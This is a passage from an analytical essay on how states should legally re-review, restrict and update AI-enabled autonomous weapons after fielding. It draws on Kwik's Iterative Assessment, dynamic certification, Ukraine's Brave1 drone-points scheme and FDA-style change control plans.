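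There are two ways to stretch the text. One is to argue that the "development" of an AI weapon continues after adoption for as long as engineers retrain it or it trains itself. This would cover the retrained classifier but not the farm trailers, because discovering a fault is not development. The other is to rely on the review's preventive purpose, since even a review held after the first deaths comes before the next attack. That reasoning would cover a newly found fault, but it gives little weight to the four stages that the treaty names.

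Buchan holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's international obligations change, even if the weapon is the same as before. If so, the word "new" can't refer only to the hardware and software. A review compares a weapon with the law, and Buchan accepts that a change in either can make the comparison out of date. It is not obvious why discovering that reviewers had misunderstood the weapon should matter less. One possible answer is that a treaty has a date and a text, while knowledge of a fault accumulates gradually, so a state can't easily say when the duty to review begins.

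Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them, may provide a broader basis for review. Goussac and Liivoja argue that this includes a duty of due diligence, and that a state which fields military AI without checking whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Because Common Article 1 does not contain the word "new" and is not limited to the period before use, they consider it a more natural basis for reviewing systems whose functioning or effects may change after fielding. The article also binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, including the United States and Israel.

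Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a legal review, but describes a review that takes place before a state fields a new weapon, and denies that the duty is identical to the one in Article 36. The disagreement is hard to settle from the text of Common Article 1, because a general promise to ensure respect for the law does not specify any procedure. A state could plausibly claim to have kept the promise by grounding a faulty drone without reopening its legal file, but that claim would be much harder to defend if the state knew about the farm trailers and did nothing.

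The rules on attacks support the same conclusion. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires militaries to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, and to take feasible precautions when choosing the means of attack. Kwik notes that the US Department of Defense's law of war manual lists investigations after an attack among the feasible precautions. Once reports show that a drone attacks farm trailers, a commander planning to send it over farmland has to take that into account.

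The duty to take precautions in an attack is a limited basis for re-review. It falls on the people who plan or decide on the attack, who are usually not the officials who approved the weapon, and it depends on what those people know. Kwik observes that without a system for gathering reports, a commander's failure to act cannot be called unreasonable, because no one has established that the risk was foreseeable. A force that does not look for faults may therefore have fewer legal duties to deal with them than a force that does.

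## What users should do before a new legal decision

A warning can reach a weapon's users within days, but a re-review may take months. In 1991 the Patriot project office warned crews ten days after it received the Israeli data. Kwik expects a re-review of the hypothetical drones would probably have taken longer than the one-month operation. Until the re-review is finished, the drones remain formally approved, and units will keep using them as before unless someone restricts them.

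The invented force of ten units makes 300 engagements a month and hits the wrong target in nine of them. If a re-review takes two months and nothing else changes, the force will make 18 more wrong strikes in that time. If the extra errors all come from the 30 monthly engagements near certain villages, keeping the drones away from those villages would prevent 12 or 13 of the 18, but the force would give up a tenth of its engagements.

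### Iterative Assessment

Kwik proposes an Iterative Assessment framework that gives lawyers and commanders separate tasks so that commanders can act before the lawyers do. The lawyers carry out Iterative Review, in which every approval is provisional. Kwik also wants the review to be proactive (collecting data without waiting for complaints), longitudinal (with no fixed end) and adaptive (so that any new restriction takes effect at once).

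Commanders have two tasks. "Iterative Awareness" means using surveillance after attacks to find out what the weapon did to civilians, and sharing the results with other units and higher command. "Proactive Response" means changing the next operation based on the reports. A commander has to respond even if the unit's own drones have never gone wrong.

### The four commanders

Kwik imagines four platoon commanders who learn that drones in their region have been killing local civilians. Commander A stops using the drone. Commander B orders extra surveillance and launches only if it finds no local civilians in the area. Commander C keeps the drone for defence, for example against a counterattack with no local civilians to misidentify. Kwik considers these three responses appropriate, although A gives up far more of the drone's military use than B or C.

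In Kwik's hypothetical case, Commander D launches after someone confirms by sight that no local civilians are wearing distinctive clothing. Kwik calls this unreasonable, even though clothing really is the cause of the fault, because D had no way of confirming that. D knew from the reports only that the victims were local civilians, and the cause might have been the tools they carried or the way they moved. Under Kwik's rule, a commander should act on the "broadest plausible hypothesis" until better information arrives.

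Kwik says that Bayesian reasoning, in which each new piece of evidence adjusts a degree of belief, strongly inspired the framework. A small calculation shows why D's evidence was weak. Suppose the drones have killed five civilians, all in traditional dress, and that 90 percent of local people dress that way. Even if clothing had nothing to do with the errors, the chance that all five victims would be wearing it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If D began by thinking that clothing was as likely as not to be the cause, and that every victim would then be wearing it, the updated probability is

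$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.59}=0.63$$

That leaves a 37 percent chance that D's precaution guards against the wrong thing. If only 20 percent of local people wore traditional dress, five such victims in a row would be very unlikely by coincidence, and D could be more than 99.9 percent sure, by the same calculation, that the precaution guards against the right thing. Because the number of deaths is the same in both cases, a commander also has to know how common the suspected cause is among people the drones did not attack.

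Starting with a broad restriction also makes a mistake less serious. If B's restriction is wider than necessary, the platoon loses some missions and can relax the rule later, but if D's is too narrow, more civilians die.

However, a unit that grounds its drones may use artillery instead, which could do more harm to civilians, or may be unable to defend itself. Kwik allows for this by making the advice depend on how necessary the weapon is to the operation. The restriction also has to work with the weapon's other settings, as the Patriot crews found when they put launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode.

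### Dynamic certification

B's and C's restrictions both permit a particular use in a particular context. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose that an authority approve a list of permitted pairs of use and context and revise it as evidence arrives. Kwik based the attributes of Iterative Review on dynamic certification, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as a process that "terminates yet starts again".

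If *U* is the set of possible uses and *C* the set of contexts, the permitted list at time *t* is a subset of all their combinations, *U* × *C*. The method does not prescribe a single test for membership. A simple one for weapons would be

$$P_t=\{(u,c)\in U\times C:\ \bar r_t(u,c)\le r_{\max}(u,c)\}$$

where *r̄*ₜ is the highest error rate that the evidence at time *t* leaves plausible for that pair, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest rate the legal reviewer accepts for it. The reviewer can set a much lower limit for a village than for an empty stretch of front. A pair leaves the list if new reports push *r̄*ₜ above the limit, and can return if later tests bring it down.

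Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and so could land on a delivery robot. They model the drone's choices as a parametric Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with some probability and the designer can write unknown probabilities as letters. In this example, *p*₁ is the chance of losing the connection and *p*₂ is the chance of regaining it.

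If the designer assumes that the two probabilities are equal, the designer can use the model to certify that the drone will complete its mission safely at least about 93 percent of the time. If tests then show that the probabilities differ, the designer has to recalculate with two unknowns, and might permit flights only where *p*₁ is between 0 and 0.15. A suburb could meet that limit, but a city full of concrete might need extra signal towers or a drone with a better radio. If the city's rooftops are safe landing places, the drone can fly there whatever the two probabilities are, but it may have to wait a long time on a roof.

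Testing has three stages, and a system can move between them in either direction. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or a model. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into difficult real situations under close control to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use it in the permitted pairs while someone monitors the results. After the first civilian deaths, Kwik's drones could go back to transitional testing for attacks near villages and stay in service elsewhere.

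The table applies this to those drones. The decisions are illustrative.

| Use and context | Before the deaths | Reports implicate local civilians, cause unknown | Engineers confirm the garment and the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a front that civilians have left | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defence of a position with no civilians nearby | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attack on farmland near the villages | Allowed | Restricted: only after surveillance finds no local civilians | Restricted in the same way |
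| Attack inside the villages | Allowed | Suspended | Suspended until a repaired version passes tests there |
| Attack near towns in another region, where nobody wears the garment | Allowed | Restricted: only after surveillance finds no civilians | Allowed |
| Unarmed flight over the villages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

While the cause is unknown, the fault might affect civilians anywhere, so the restriction also covers towns in the other region, where nothing has gone wrong. Once engineers have confirmed the cause, the force can lift the restriction there, as the row for that region shows.

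Dynamic certification is better at organising a response to a fault than at finding it, because some of the contexts that matter are hard to foresee. An engineer can measure the radio signal in a suburb before the first flight, but nobody would have listed a garment seen from one particular angle as a context until people had died.

### Who can order each step

An operator can cancel an attack if the weapon still has a communications link, or decline to launch the next one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires controls with clear procedures for switching functions off. It also requires commanders of major US commands to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, but nothing in the directive prevents a commander from restricting its use further. A platoon commander can therefore do what A, B or C did without waiting for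 a lawyer, but their order protects only the civilians in that platoon's area.

Somebody has to extend the restriction to every unit that has the drone. A theatre commander could do this on the advice of a theatre legal adviser, who sees reports from many units and is closer to the fighting than the lawyers in the capital. In their Lieber Institute post, McKee and Colclough call the US Army's central review office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with battlefield innovation. They suggest that unit legal advisers could do preliminary reviews and that theatre staffs could review modifications to a weapon once headquarters has approved its basic version. They want to get modified weapons into use faster, but a theatre adviser with the authority to approve a modification could also have the authority to suspend a use.

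The national authority can suspend the weapon in every theatre, order the re-review or revoke the approval. It should also be the only one of the four that can widen the approved conditions of use. Otherwise, a commander under pressure could turn a temporary exception into a new approval.

The American directive contains no procedure for suspending a fielded weapon while officials decide whether it needs another review, but it does let senior officials ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A future version could therefore add a suspension procedure or remove some existing checks.

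A 2026 Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones shows how an armed force can set deadlines for such decisions. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* lists the memorandum's main rules. Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials may give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests support a low or manageable risk. Every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a timeline and a route to higher authority, and requests left unanswered for 30 days go to the Secretary's office.

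A restriction on an autonomous weapon could work the same way. A named person would be responsible for it, and a higher authority would have to confirm, change or lift it by a set date. Letting restrictions lapse automatically on that date would be dangerous, because the busiest headquarters would then lift them by failing to review them.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the same memorandum also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. This pressure against refusing makes sense for a base threatened by drones. The same requirement for autonomous weapons would discourage the cautious first response that Kwik recommends, unless officials also had to record the risk to civilians of leaving the weapon in use.

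### What evidence should lift a restriction

Users should need less evidence to impose a restriction than to lift it. Two verified errors in 60 may be a false alarm, but they justify keeping a drone away from a few villages for a week.

If the restriction keeps armed drones away from the villages, a month without wrong strikes there doesn't show that the fault is fixed. The evidence has to come from replayed images, controlled trials or unarmed flights in which the recognition software runs and the drone records each person it would have attacked. By the earlier rule of thumb, about 300 independent checks without an error would support an error rate below 1 percent. The checks would have to include people in the garment, seen from many angles, or they could miss the fault as the original tests did.

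Finding the cause of an error can justify narrowing a restriction if engineers can produce the error at will and stop it by removing the suspected trigger, but it does not always justify lifting the restriction. Officers might be able to use Kwik's hypothetical language model again if they had a list of urgent words to avoid, but Kwik thinks it more prudent to retire the model and test it further.

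The level of command that lifts a restriction should be at least as high as the level that imposed it. Commander B can decide that a particular valley is empty today, but a platoon should not be able to end a theatre-wide suspension just because its own drones have performed well. Six outcomes without an error are very weak evidence about the error rate.

### The objection that civilians pay for the learning

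The moral problem with provisional approval is that the force uses a weapon the reviewer accepts may have a hidden fault, and the fault comes to light when it kills someone. Kwik compares the process with drug certification, and Bakirtzis and colleagues call the US system for approving drugs an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work. But unlike patients in a drug trial, the villagers in Kwik's drone example did not consent to the risk and had nothing to gain from it.

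Kwik answers that no amount of testing can reveal some faults beforehand. Calling the approval final would not have given the reviewer more evidence or saved the first people killed, but a provisional approval makes it easier to prevent later deaths. Kwik adds that if a review covers only a weapon's normal expected use, as many lawyers think, a reasonable belief that the weapon is lawful is enough until new information defeats it. Kwik concedes that the tension is unlikely to be fully resolved.

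The answer works against someone who prefers a single, final review, but it is weaker against someone who would keep the weapon out of populated areas or not field it at all. Kwik acknowledges that refusing authorisation is the most effective way to reduce the risk, but the framework deals with cases in which a reasonable decision maker has chosen to go ahead. Reviewers might also accept less thorough testing because they expect to correct the approval later. Kwik rules this out by assuming that everyone acts in good faith and has already met the existing duties to test and review, which may not be true of real armed forces.

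Supporters of dynamic certification share some of this worry. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) argues that "deploy and monitor" is likely to cause repeated failures. It proposes that an authority grant narrow permissions first, widen them only as evidence accumulates, and restrict or revoke them if performance gets worse. In its example, a drone begins with daytime flights over rural areas and earns permission to fly at night or over denser populations. The equivalent for a weapon would be to start where there are no civilians and to fly unarmed over villages before any armed use there. This would expose civilians to much less risk while the armed force learns how the weapon performs, but the force would have to wait longer for full use of it.

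Provisional approval is also hard to defend if no one has arranged to collect the data it depends on, because the approval is then in effect permanent. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI weapon or tool. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten is a small sample out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

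Kwik acknowledges that Iterative Review is much more demanding than an ordinary review, and that the whole framework needs staff, communication networks and surveillance that many states would struggle to provide. If manufacturers were required to build monitoring into their weapons, it could take over some of the work. The framework is not binding, though Kwik thinks it might form part of the duty of constant care on a generous reading of the law.

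### What a commander can claim not to have known

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted him of one charge because his decision had seemed justified to him at the time. In Kwik's drone case, the rule protects the platoon commanders who launched drones before anyone had linked the deaths. Kwik adds that a decision maker who did not know of a risk lacks mens rea, the guilty state of mind that a crime requires, even if the risk was technically knowable.

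Once a commander has read a warning that the drones are misidentifying local civilians, another death from the same cause is foreseeable, and Kwik argues that carrying on as before would be unreasonable. It would not necessarily be a crime, because knowing of a risk is different from intending to attack civilians, and international courts have not always agreed on whether recklessness is enough.

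How much the commander knows depends on what the warning contains. A Patriot crew could have read the vague 1991 message carefully and still not known that its battery was in danger. A useful warning includes the weapon and software version, what has happened, the uses and contexts affected, and instructions for units to follow until the next message. The sender should also record who received it and when. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether a commander ignored the warning or never received it.

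Responsibility can also move up the chain of command. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, proposes that after each strike that AI recommended, units record the model, its confidence and the evidence people used to check it. Formation headquarters would then review the records together. The article bases this on command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which deal with superiors who fail to prevent or report breaches by their subordinates.

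That doctrine is hard to apply to a faulty drone, because a drone is not a subordinate and its error is not by itself a breach. It is easier to apply if a platoon commander has seen the warning and keeps launching over the villages without precautions. That commander may be breaching the duty to take precautions, and a superior who receives the strike records and lets the launches continue could also be responsible.

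## How repairs are tested and approved at wartime speed

Commanders will want to lift a restriction as soon as the developer has repaired the weapon. A drone that mistakes farm trailers for missile launchers, for example, is of little use in farming country until it is repaired. But the repair is a new version of the software, which may contain new faults.

### From field report to installed update

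In the farm trailer case, the repair begins when a unit's report and sensor images reach the developer. Engineers replay the images to reproduce the error, then gather more pictures of trailers. Someone has to establish what each picture shows, because wrong labels would train the software to make errors. The engineers then retrain the classifier on the old and new images.

Retraining can damage abilities that worked before. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so changing them to correct how it labels trailers may also change how it labels ambulances. Engineers check for this damage with regression testing, in which they run the old and new versions on a fixed set of images and compare the answers. The set needs many images of buses, tractors, ambulances and people in local dress as well as military targets, and it should permanently include the images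 behind every error that units have reported.

The developer should not hold all of the test images. Suppose the legal reviewer allows at most 10 errors in 1,000 images, and each retrained version errs on 2 percent of images. Any one version has about a 1 percent chance of passing by luck. If hurried engineers try 20 versions and submit the first that passes, the chance that one gets through rises to nearly 20 percent, assuming the results are independent. A separate team could prevent most of this by testing the final candidate once on images the developer has never seen. The test would add little delay because it takes hours of computing at most.

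In the legal check that follows, the reviewer needs to know what changed, how the new version did in the tests, and which images it now labels differently. Pump Court Chambers advises developers to keep change logs and to design their testing so that each update comes with proof of compliance, because a state facing a "black box" has to start its review from scratch. This would save time, but the company that wants the update approved would also be choosing the evidence.

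After approval, the force can release the update to a few units first and compare their results with everyone else's before sending it to the rest. It then has to confirm that each unit has installed the update, because delivery can be slow. The 1991 Patriot software correction took ten days to reach Dhahran. If 70 percent of a fleet has a repaired version with a 1 percent error rate and the rest still errs 3 percent of the time, the fleet's overall error rate is 1.6 percent, which makes the repair look less effective than it is. More seriously, if a commander lifts the restriction on the day the update is released, drones that don't have it yet will fly over the farms again.

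The launch station should therefore report which software version each serial number carries, and the restriction should end for each drone once it has the update. Much of a fleet of cheap attack drones may still be in boxes, so somebody has to unpack and update them, or mark them for use elsewhere.

### Ukraine's direct exchange

Ukraine has a very short path between users and developers. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme awards units "ePoints" for confirmed hits. Since August 2025, units have been able to spend these points on Brave1 Market, a state-run online marketplace for military equipment. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, the first order reached the front in six days.

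A unit orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery. By June 2026, more than 400 units had ordered over 500,000 drones, and their orders for all equipment totalled more than 33 billion hryvnias, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. About 95 percent of drone units had joined by April, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the National Guard alone held over 1.7 million points worth $195 million, or about $115 per point.

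Units must support each claim with at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In the case it describes, one video came from the attack drone and the other from a surveillance drone that filmed the body afterwards. Analysts in Kyiv check the uploads, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

This monitoring is better in one respect than what most armed forces have, because footage from a second drone can help establish what the first one hit. American investigators in Iraq and Syria often could not do that from their own files. Manufacturers also learn quickly which products soldiers want. The ministry uses the orders and data from its DELTA battle-management system to decide what to buy centrally.

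Most of the drones in the scheme have pilots, so its results are limited evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. But the scheme does show what a fast feedback loop can achieve and what it can omit.

### What the points reward

Units earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one, the BBC reported. An infantryman was worth 12 points in 2025, according to The Washington Post, enough for nearly $1,400 of equipment at November's rate. In autumn 2025, officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier so that units would concentrate on soldiers. The ministry also gives points for reconnaissance, supply and evacuation missions.

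A newer rule multiplies the points units earn for innovative uses of uncrewed systems. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* says this helps the ministry find and spread effective tactics. The rule also gives units extra points for the uses that a legal reviewer is least likely to have considered.

Neither ministry announcement mentions deducting points for harming civilians or awarding them for reporting that a drone attacked the wrong target. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by the US Army lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, still favours the scheme. It argues that the videos create a permanent record that can deter unlawful attacks, and presumes that only lawful attacks earn points. It accepts that units might leave out questionable strikes if they can choose what to submit, and might attack on incomplete intelligence to gain points.

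The law firm Proelium Law points out that IHL regulates attacks, but not an armed force's internal incentives. So the scheme can be legal and still be a poor source of evidence about misidentification, because a unit that has hit a farm trailer gains nothing by uploading the video. A developer can use an archive of claimed hits to see what successful strikes look like, but nobody can work out an error rate from it.

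### Sharing battlefield data

Ukraine also gives developers data for training AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA. About 30 Ukrainian companies use it, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. They get the data free but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

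In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign state with access to the platform. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to a dozen British companies will work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect its troops. The delay is sensible, but it means British engineers who depend on the platform will learn of new faults late.

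The ministry says a system trained on this data detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes a civilian object for a target. The head of one company told The New York Times, according to Fakti.bg, that false signals during training were below 5 percent. This could mean that fewer than 5 percent of alerts were false, or that the system flagged fewer than 5 percent of civilian objects. On a road with ten military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, software that finds 70 percent of the military vehicles would flag seven of them. At a rate of 5 percent, it would usually flag no civilian vehicles under the first reading, but ten under the second.

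A legal reviewer would need to know which is meant, and would need images of civilian objects to check it. The ministry says the data covers tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets. The dataset may well contain civilian vehicles too, but the ministry does not list them.

The ministry's September 2026 test had a similar emphasis. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The reported requirements did not include leaving civilian vehicles alone. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use this technology.

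### Where legal review enters the Ukrainian loop

Ukraine must review new weapons because it has joined Additional Protocol I. In a 2024 report on how it applies IHL, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote that its Legal Department was doing these reviews case by case. The ministry expected to adopt a formal system by the end of that year, with a commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist.

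A small part can determine whether a weapon is lawful. In 2024 the department reviewed three explosive devices for use against infantry and found them lawful as long as a soldier sets them off by remote control and nobody can fit a detonator that the victim triggers. A manufacturer or a unit could add such a detonator without altering the explosive, but the devices would then be anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Convention bans. Ukraine was still applying the convention in 2024, but in 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation.

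New drones reach Ukraine's forces through codification, the procedure that registers a model for military supply. In *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, the Ministry of Defence promises to finish the procedure within 10 days if the manufacturer's technical papers are complete. The guide does not mention a legal review. In 2026 the government simplified the rules again. UA.News' *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives* reports that manufacturers no longer have to show that the armed forces need a particular model, but officials must still verify its specifications and test results.

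UA.News also reports that the ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about nine every working day. A commission of three people could not examine nine models a day carefully, though many were presumably not weapons and the Legal Department could review some separately. The count excludes software updates to existing models.

### Tyres on tanks

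The US Army has a more developed system of legal review, but McKee and Colclough argue in a Lieber Institute post that it may be too slow for a war like Ukraine's. In their scenario, the enemy disguises its tanks with tyres. Developers may have only hours to teach the weapons to recognise the disguised tanks, and by the time lawyers have approved the update, the enemy may have thought of something else.

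Requests for a new review of a substantially modified weapon go to the Army's National Security Law Division. McKee and Colclough do not say how long the division takes. Their argument is about how the review process is structured, and simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a central office can finish 20 reviews a month. If requests arrive at random and the work on each varies widely, queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision as

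$$T=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where *μ* is the number of reviews the office can finish in a month and *λ* is the number of requests it receives. With 10 requests a month, a decision takes three days on average. With 18 it takes 15 days, and with 19 a month. An office that copes well in peacetime can therefore slow down very suddenly when developers start sending more updates, even though its lawyers work as fast as before.

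### Three ways to speed up the review

McKee and Colclough propose letting lawyers in the units do the first review, with final approval moving to higher levels as the weapon matures. In peacetime, for example, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while soldiers were still experimenting with a weapon, and the National Security Law Division could finish the review after the Army bought the weapon. During combat operations, the Army could let lower levels approve more.

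Under the next proposal, headquarters would review a base system, and theatre commanders and their lawyers would review modifications to it. The Army would also define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires another legal review.

They would also set up a fast review board within the National Security Law Division, with authority to set priorities and speed up critical cases. Software could handle the paperwork, and AI could screen and rank the requests.

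Delegation takes requests out of the queue, so the remaining cases move faster. A board that only reorders the queue gets urgent cases through sooner by making the others wait longer. Screening helps more if it removes minor changes altogether, but a dangerous change that the software misclassifies as minor might then never reach a lawyer. A person should check a random sample of the requests that the software screens out.

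Delegating reviews to brigade lawyers takes away some of their independence. A brigade lawyer advises the commander who wants the update, works close to the soldiers who may die without it, and may have no engineer to consult. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* says that reviews of weapons altered by soldiers during a war need not be burdensome, but must be systematic, meet a minimum standard and take place at a high level of authority. It cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who read the negotiating history of Article 36 as requiring review by the national government.

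The second proposal comes closest to satisfying both sides, provided that the national reviewers specify in advance which changes are allowed in theatre. The theatre lawyer then only has to confirm that an update stays within limits that someone more independent has set. An instruction to "review modifications to ensure compliance" is too vague to achieve this.

### Pre-agreed change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses such limits for AI medical devices. Their makers also want to retrain the software after approval, and a new application for every significant change would be slow. Since 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change that would normally need an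 application still needs one.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

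A weapons version could use the same parts. This table applies them to the tyres, and the details are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What it would specify for a weapon | In the tyre case |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Which recognition faults the developer may correct | Recognising approved types of tank when something covers them |
| Excluded changes | Whatever needs a full review | New types of target, new areas of use, less human control |
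| Data | Where images come from and who confirms the labels | Tanks confirmed by a second source, and civilian vehicles that carry tyres |
| Tests | Limits on errors, and who runs the tests | No more errors on civilian vehicles than the approved version made, on images held by a separate team |
| Release | Who signs, which units go first, how to return to the old version | A theatre lawyer signs, two units try it, and every station reports its version |
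| Impact | Risks of each change and of all changes together | A lorry taking old tyres to a dump might look like a tank |
| Expiry | When the plan ends | After a fixed number of updates or a set date |

Under this plan, an update could go out within hours if the images and the test team were ready, because the lawyers would already have done their slowest work. The national reviewer would receive the record the same day and could recall the update.

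The comparison with the FDA has limits. The FDA is separate from both the company that makes a device and the hospital that uses it, whereas a military legal reviewer usually works for the ministry that wants the weapon. Enemies also disguise targets to fool a weapon's sensors, a problem that medical scanners do not face with diseases. A plan cannot list every trick an enemy might try, but it can describe a class of tricks, such as coverings on vehicles that are already approved targets.

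Some enemy tricks should fall outside any repair plan. If the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary civilian vans, a developer could retrain the software to attack vans, but someone first has to decide whether a weapon that cannot see inside a van may attack one at all. That decision justifies the delay of a full review, and commanders can use piloted drones in the meantime.

### What American software rules already provide

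The Pentagon already buys much of its software in a way that allows frequent updates. Under its Software Acquisition Pathway, a programme plans first, then writes, tests and delivers software in short, repeated cycles while staying in touch with users. The pathway also uses a "continuous authority to operate", a standing security approval that lets a programme release updates without a new authorisation each time. The Pentagon therefore already approves processes as well as finished products, at least for cybersecurity.

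*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* examined how well acquisition rules would serve AI by following two invented programmes, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. The rules consistently supported building software in modules and general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was developed, deciding when to retrain it, and dealing with drift. Other Pentagon guidance filled some of these gaps, but programme offices would have to find and interpret it themselves.

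This was a paper exercise, and a careful programme office might do much better than the rules require. But the weak areas matter a great deal for legal review, because a programme could follow the pathway, deliver an update every week and still be unable to tell a lawyer which images went into which version. The study mentions one remedy, an "AI bill of materials", which lists the datasets and training settings behind a model. If each release had such a list, the reviewer could at least see whether the new training data contained anything besides trailers.

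### Small updates that add up

Every retrained version differs a little from the last, so a regression test has to allow small differences. If testers compare each version only with the one before, those differences can add up unnoticed.

The rule should compare each version with the one that the legal reviewer approved. If *e*ₖ is the number of errors that version *k* makes and *e*₀ the number that the approved version made, the test is

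$$e_k-e_0\le 5$$

The first two updates pass, with 12 and 14 errors. The third has 16 and fails. The developer then has to repair it or ask for a new review, and could not use a pre-agreed plan to avoid this.

Error counts will not reveal every important change that builds up over several updates, because an update can make a weapon more accurate while also giving it more autonomy. For example, a drone may start out with an operator who picks a vehicle and steers the drone onto it. One update keeps the drone on the chosen vehicle if the radio link fails. Another lets it find the vehicle again after smoke has hidden it. A third lets it switch to a similar vehicle nearby if the first has gone, and a fourth removes the need to choose a vehicle at the start. Each update looks modest and may reduce errors, but together they produce an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed as one.

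Something like this progression is already available. The Ukrainian ministry lists two common uses for models trained on its data. In the first, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself at the end of the flight. In the second, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". A company could train models for both uses on the same images.

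A change plan for weapons therefore needs a second limit, separate from accuracy. It should list the decisions a person makes in the approved version, such as choosing the target, setting the area and cancelling the attack. An update that hands any of these decisions to the software should go to the national reviewer, however well it performs in tests. A theatre lawyer can check this in minutes by asking the developer what the operator no longer has to do.

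## Why developers and users withhold information, and what could change it

A lawyer who asks a developer what an update changes usually has to take the developer's word for it. Goussac and Liivoja see this as one reason legal reviews of military AI are not enough on their own. The state still has the duty to review a weapon, but private companies hold much of the information and expertise that a reviewer needs. Trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and the reviewers' own lack of technical knowledge can each keep the state from getting them.

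The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier post by the same two lawyers, adds that armed forces buy some AI more like a service than a product. A state can retest a rifle it owns at any time, but when a company keeps updating the software it supplies, the contract may determine whether the state can still run last year's version.

A company's refusal to share information does not release the state from its duty. The state has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale.

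### Why developers hold back

Trade secrets are a weak reason for a company to withhold test results and change logs, because it can usually disclose them without giving away its method. The company's training data and methods may be most of its advantage over its rivals, but a legal reviewer rarely needs the network's weights or source code.

Liability is a harder problem. Pump Court Chambers warns developers that courts in several countries have been willing to question companies, and the people who run them, about what they supplied and what they knew. A cautious company might respond by monitoring its weapons closely, but a cynical one might stop collecting failure reports, because it is hard to prove that a company knew about a fault it never looked for. If the contract required monitoring, failing to monitor would itself be a breach.

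Some engineers also lack the security clearance to see the images they need to diagnose a fault. A force can station a few cleared engineers with its units, or let a company's staff work on images inside a government system, as Ukraine does with British companies.

Pump Court Chambers argues that developers benefit from good evidence, because procurement, export licences and updates all move faster for a weapon they have documented well. This gives them an incentive before the sale, but afterwards a company that reports a serious fault may have its weapon grounded while a competitor that reports less goes on selling.

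### Why users hold back

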